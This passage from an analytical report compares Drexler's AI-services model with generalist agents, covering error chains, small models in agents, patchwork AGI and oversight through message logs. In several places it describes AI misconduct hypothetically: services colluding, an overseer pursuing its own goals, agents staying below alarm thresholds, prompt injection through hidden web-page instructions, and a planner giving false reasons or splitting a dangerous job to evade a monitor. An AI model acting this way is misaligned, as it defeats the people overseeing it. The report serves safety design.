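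One reason is that many tasks don't divide neatly. While writing his critique, Ngo had to keep revising his overall impression of Drexler's ideas, and it is hard to see how one service could understand the ideas while another wrote the essay. He objects to requiring that people can specify, or at least understand, what each module does and how it communicates, because systems that learn their own internal organisation tend to do better. He doesn't object to modules in general, since a trained network may develop its own.

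Drexler answers that large tasks already have a structure. A chemical company needs organic chemists and financial managers, and merging their daily work would bring little benefit. A single system that ran the company would need similar internal divisions, which would be harder to see. Both arguments seem right about their own examples, because a company can divide its work into departments but an essay is difficult to write that way.

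Ngo's other argument from efficiency is that people use the same mental faculties for most of what they do. If many services need the same faculties, it may be more efficient to build those faculties once, in a system that can also learn new tasks quickly. Developments since 2019 mostly support this argument. General language models now hold the top places on Playground's robot-control index and can design proteins, although specialised models still helped with the proteins. Developers often give one generalist many bounded jobs, which fits Drexler's prediction about tasks better than his prediction about how people would build the systems.

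It may also be hard to keep the tasks bounded. Suppose a company's AI adviser becomes so good that the chief executive can no longer improve on its advice. Competition then pushes the company to remove the executive and give the system a goal such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agrees that this would be dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats. Supporters of the services model reply that a human could still approve important decisions without much delay, since the AI would do most of the work. But approval provides little control if the person can't tell a good plan from a bad one.

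Services might also combine into something that behaves like an agent without anyone intending it. Drexler takes this seriously and sees no sharp line between agents and other systems. He suggests making collusion difficult by having several different systems propose answers and others criticise them, giving each only the information it needs and no memory of earlier problems. Even with such services, he expects people to build unified agents unless someone prevents it, and he hopes advanced services will already be available to help control them.

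### Errors pass between models as messages

Two separately trained models can't interfere with each other internally, because their features never contribute to the same activation vector. Editing a chemistry model's weights leaves a law model's weights unchanged. The features within each model can still interfere with each other a lot, as they did in the 100-dimensional specialists in the earlier calculation.

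The models affect each other through messages, and converting activations to text works rather like rounding. Suppose a chemistry model writes "flammable" when an internal reading is above 0.5. If interference lowers the reading from 0.9 to 0.7, the message stays the same and the next model is unaffected. If interference lowers it from 0.6 to 0.4, the message becomes "not flammable", and the next model receives a false statement with no sign that the decision was close.

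Correct messages can also cause errors if one model outputs "store below 40" in degrees Fahrenheit and another processes it as Celsius. The planner may also choose the wrong tool and send a question about a medicine's safe dose to a model of industrial poisons. Matching by vectors doesn't prevent this, because tools with similar descriptions will have similar vectors even when the difference between them matters.

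Errors also accumulate. If a job has ten steps, each step is 99% reliable and errors are independent, the chance that every step succeeds is

0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904.

About one job in ten therefore fails. With 100 such steps, only 37% of jobs succeed. To make the ten-step job 99% reliable, each step must succeed about 99.9% of the time.

Assuming that errors are independent makes little difference to the worst case here. The ten-step job would succeed 90% of the time if no two steps ever failed on the same job, and 99% of the time if the steps always failed together. Shared weaknesses can therefore make a chain more reliable than independent errors would, because they concentrate the failures in fewer jobs.

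Shared weaknesses are much less desirable between a checker and the model it checks. Suppose a second model reviews every step, catches 90% of the errors, never rejects correct work, and has each step it rejects repeated once. The ten-step job then succeeds about 98.9% of the time. If the checker is a copy of the model it checks and misses half the errors, the job succeeds about 95% of the time. This supports Drexler's preference for critics that differ from the systems they criticise.

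A generalist working alone would also make mistakes over ten steps, so the comparison depends on whether specialists' greater accuracy makes up for errors in passing work between them. Suppose specialists cut the error rate of each step from 1% to 0.5%, but each of the nine handovers fails 1% of the time. The specialists then complete the whole job 87% of the time, compared with 90% for the generalist. At these error rates, the specialists do better only if handovers fail less than about 0.56% of the time.

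### Small models in agent systems

Developers have a strong financial reason to use composite systems. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a paper from NVIDIA researchers, argues that small language models can handle most of the work in AI agents, which tends to be repetitive and limited in scope. It defines small models as those that can run on an ordinary consumer device, which in 2025 included most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. It estimates that a 7-billion-parameter model costs 10 to 30 times less to run than a model with 70 to 175 billion.

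NVIDIA has a commercial interest in this question. The paper's evidence includes NVIDIA's own small models. The company sells chips that run both small and large models, so it could gain from the use of either, but it would benefit if cheaper models led to wider use of agents, as the researchers expect.

The researchers estimated how many of the large-model calls in three open-source agents could go to specialised small models. They judged this from what the agents do and did not test any replacements. The last column is this report's own calculation, which assumes that all calls cost the same before any replacement and that small models are 10 to 30 times cheaper.

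| Agent | What it does | Calls small models could handle | Remaining cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | Imitates a software company | 60% | 42–46% |
| Open Operator | Automates office workflows | 40% | 61–64% |
| Cradle | Operates programs through the screen | 70% | 32–37% |

The calls still sent to large models include those for adaptive planning, debugging, multi-step reasoning and handling unexpected errors. Even in the most favourable case, calls to large models would make up most of the remaining cost.

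Another 2025 survey, *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems*, similarly recommends using small models by default and large ones for the hardest cases. Its examples of hard cases include safety-critical judgement, so this design relies on a generalist for some of the decisions that matter most for safety.

Small models often aren't narrow in the sense the interference argument requires. The NVIDIA researchers suggest recording an agent's calls, sorting them into recurring tasks, and fine-tuning a small model for each task on 10,000 to 100,000 examples. But many of the models they recommend starting from were trained on broad data, and fine-tuning doesn't necessarily remove what the model learned earlier. A small model also usually has fewer dimensions per layer than a large one, so its features may overlap more.

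The researchers do identify a practical advantage of narrow behaviour. If a program accepts only one format, a model that always uses that format will cause fewer errors than one that occasionally switches to another, whether or not interference inside the model changes.

They also consider the objection that large models understand language and the world better. They reply that agents divide complex problems into subtasks so simple that this general understanding hardly matters. That may well be true of the models doing the subtasks, but the planner still has to understand the problem well enough to divide it.

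### What the planner has to know

Suppose a manufacturer asks a composite system to deliver 20 tonnes of a peroxide solution to a customer abroad in July, as cheaply as possible. In this invented example, a chemistry model can predict that the liquid becomes unstable above 30°C, and a law model can identify that stricter rules apply above a concentration of 50%. A logistics model finds the cheapest route, which includes three days on an open dock.

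The plan can be dangerous even if each model answers its own question correctly, because the dock may be hotter than 30°C. The planner has to link a delay in transport to a question about chemistry. It might also propose diluting the solution from 60% to 30% to avoid the stricter rules, but the same amount of peroxide would then require 40 tonnes of solution, which could make the route too expensive.

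Drexler argues that coordinating specialists requires only a small part of their knowledge, and this is mostly true here. The planner needs to take into account that heat can affect chemicals, that concentration can affect their legal status, and that dilution adds weight. It doesn't need the details of how the peroxide breaks down, the wording of the law or the shipping timetable. But each fact it needs connects two subjects, so a strict specialist may not have learned it. The number of pairs of subjects to consider rises from three with three subjects to 190 with 20.

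Ngo thinks an overseer that can combine services for any new task would need to understand the world broadly, and perhaps to carry out plans over long periods. He worries that if the overseer developed its own goals, it could use the other services to pursue them. He expects Drexler to reply that the overseer could consist of bounded services too. That would work only if planning can also be divided, which brings back their disagreement about dividing tasks.

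A developer could try to avoid a broad planner by having every specialist review the whole plan, but the chemistry model would then have to be less narrow. It could detect the problem only if it had learned enough geography and logistics to infer that three days on a dock in July could mean high temperatures.

Another solution is a standard form that lists each product's maximum temperature and each route's expected temperature. An ordinary program can compare the two numbers without knowing any chemistry. The form's designers supply the broad understanding in advance. This works well for routine shipments but leaves out dangers the designers didn't anticipate. An open-ended assistant can't rely on such forms for everything its users might request.

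The planner may therefore have the interference problem that the specialists were meant to avoid. Leaving out the details of each subject would help only a little, because interference depends more on the model's width and on how many features are active at once. Orders like this one combine chemistry, law and logistics, so the planner also can't avoid interference by overlapping only the features of subjects that rarely occur together.

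Breadth does give the planner one safety advantage, since the planner can refuse a request based on the user's purpose, which a narrow chemistry model can't detect.

General language models also directed the combinations of models discussed earlier, for designing proteins and controlling robots. These combinations show that specialists can add useful skills to a generalist, but not that a composite system can work without one.

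### Facts kept outside the network

A planner can look facts up in a database instead of storing them all in its weights, and a database is much easier to correct. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* reports that DeepMind's RETRO, a language model with 7.5 billion parameters and a large external text database, predicted text about as well as GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. This suggests that a database can hold much of what a large model stores in its weights.

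Deleting a record from a database leaves the other records unchanged, which knowledge editing can't guarantee for facts in a model's weights. But deleting the record removes the fact from the system only if the model hasn't also learned it. A model trained on a hundred articles about the Space Needle may still place it in Seattle after the database entry is deleted.

To prevent this, a developer has to keep the fact out of the weights during training. The developer could let the model read facts from the database without training it to predict them, as Rathi and Radford did with medical tokens. Drexler expects that, under the right training pressures, a system with efficient access to an outside resource won't develop the same ability internally. This is plausible for a telephone number, since the model gains little by memorising a number it can always look up, but less plausible for a fact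 that helps the model predict many other things.

Even a complete deletion may not be enough if the model can work out the fact from the remaining records. If the database still describes a walk from Pike Place Market to the Space Needle, the model can infer that both are in the same city. Skills such as programming are even harder to remove this way, because they don't consist of separate records.

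A database does not remove interference either. When the model looks up a fact about peroxide, the concepts in the retrieved text become active in the same layers as the rest of the request. The weights may hold fewer facts, but the number of features active at once could stay the same or rise.

### When safe parts form a dangerous whole

A narrow model may be safe because it lacks some dangerous ability, but a group of models can have abilities that none of its members has. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind suggest that general intelligence could first appear this way, a possibility they call patchwork AGI. In their example, several agents produce a financial report. One gathers news and company filings, another extracts the figures, a third writes code to analyse them, and an orchestrator assigns the work and writes the conclusions.

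General ability could emerge from narrow agents gradually, as people add agents with new skills, or suddenly, if someone introduces a much better orchestrator. Tomašev and colleagues think it could even emerge without an orchestrator, if agents can find each other and exchange work through standard protocols. A developer who tests only individual agents might not notice it. The argument is theoretical, and the paper reports no experiment in which this happened.

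Testing each specialist separately leaves a gap in the safety case. A model that designs molecules and a service that orders chemicals could each pass a safety test, while a planner that controls both could obtain something dangerous. Agents can also coordinate without exchanging suspicious messages. Tomašev and colleagues cite research in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices high just by observing the market. An attacker might not need to control any of the agents, because a web page with hidden instructions can mislead one agent, which then passes bad information to the others.

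They propose restricting how agents interact. Each agent would have a registered role and access only to what that role requires. An agent that runs code, for instance, could contact one that reads private data only through a monitored gateway. Tamper-proof records would show who did what, and automatic limits would slow or stop unusual activity. The researchers think this could make a group of agents easier to govern than a single AGI, because people would regulate visible transactions rather than an opaque process inside one model.

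They also acknowledge problems with this approach. The system is useful only if it can affect the outside world, and every connection that allows this is a possible way around the controls. Agents may communicate too often for people to check, and may learn to stay just below the level of activity that triggers an alarm. Safety checks also take time and money, which could put safer agents at a disadvantage. The researchers still want developers to audit each agent's internals, which they say is difficult partly because of superposition.

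### Reading messages and reading activations

Messages are easier to read than activations, but they contain different information.

| What an overseer wants to know | Messages between models | Activations inside a model |
|---|---|---|
| Which tool the planner used, and what it sent | Complete if every call is recorded | Indirect evidence at best |
| Why the planner used it | Only the reason it gave | Sometimes, with a reliable probe |
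| What a model knew but did not send | No | Sometimes, if someone knows what to look for |
| Whether several calls together are dangerous | Yes, if someone understands the whole record | Perhaps, in the planner |

Drexler gives an example of how such a record could help. A system that organises food production would normally use services for cooking and delivery. If it also uses a service for making nerve poisons, the overseer has good reason to investigate, even without knowing how any of the models work.

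This kind of monitoring works better with narrow services, because the overseer can infer something about the purpose of a request from which service the planner chooses. If the planner sends every request to the same general language model, the overseer learns very little from the list of calls and has to read the requests. Specialists therefore have a monitoring advantage that doesn't depend on interference and can remain when people combine them.

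The advantage is smaller if the planner hides what it is doing. It can give false reasons for its requests or divide a dangerous job into steps that look harmless separately. For example, it might send separate requests about storing a chemical, a building's ventilation, and delivery times. A monitor would need to understand how those subjects fit together to recognise the plan, so it may have to be as broad as the planner.
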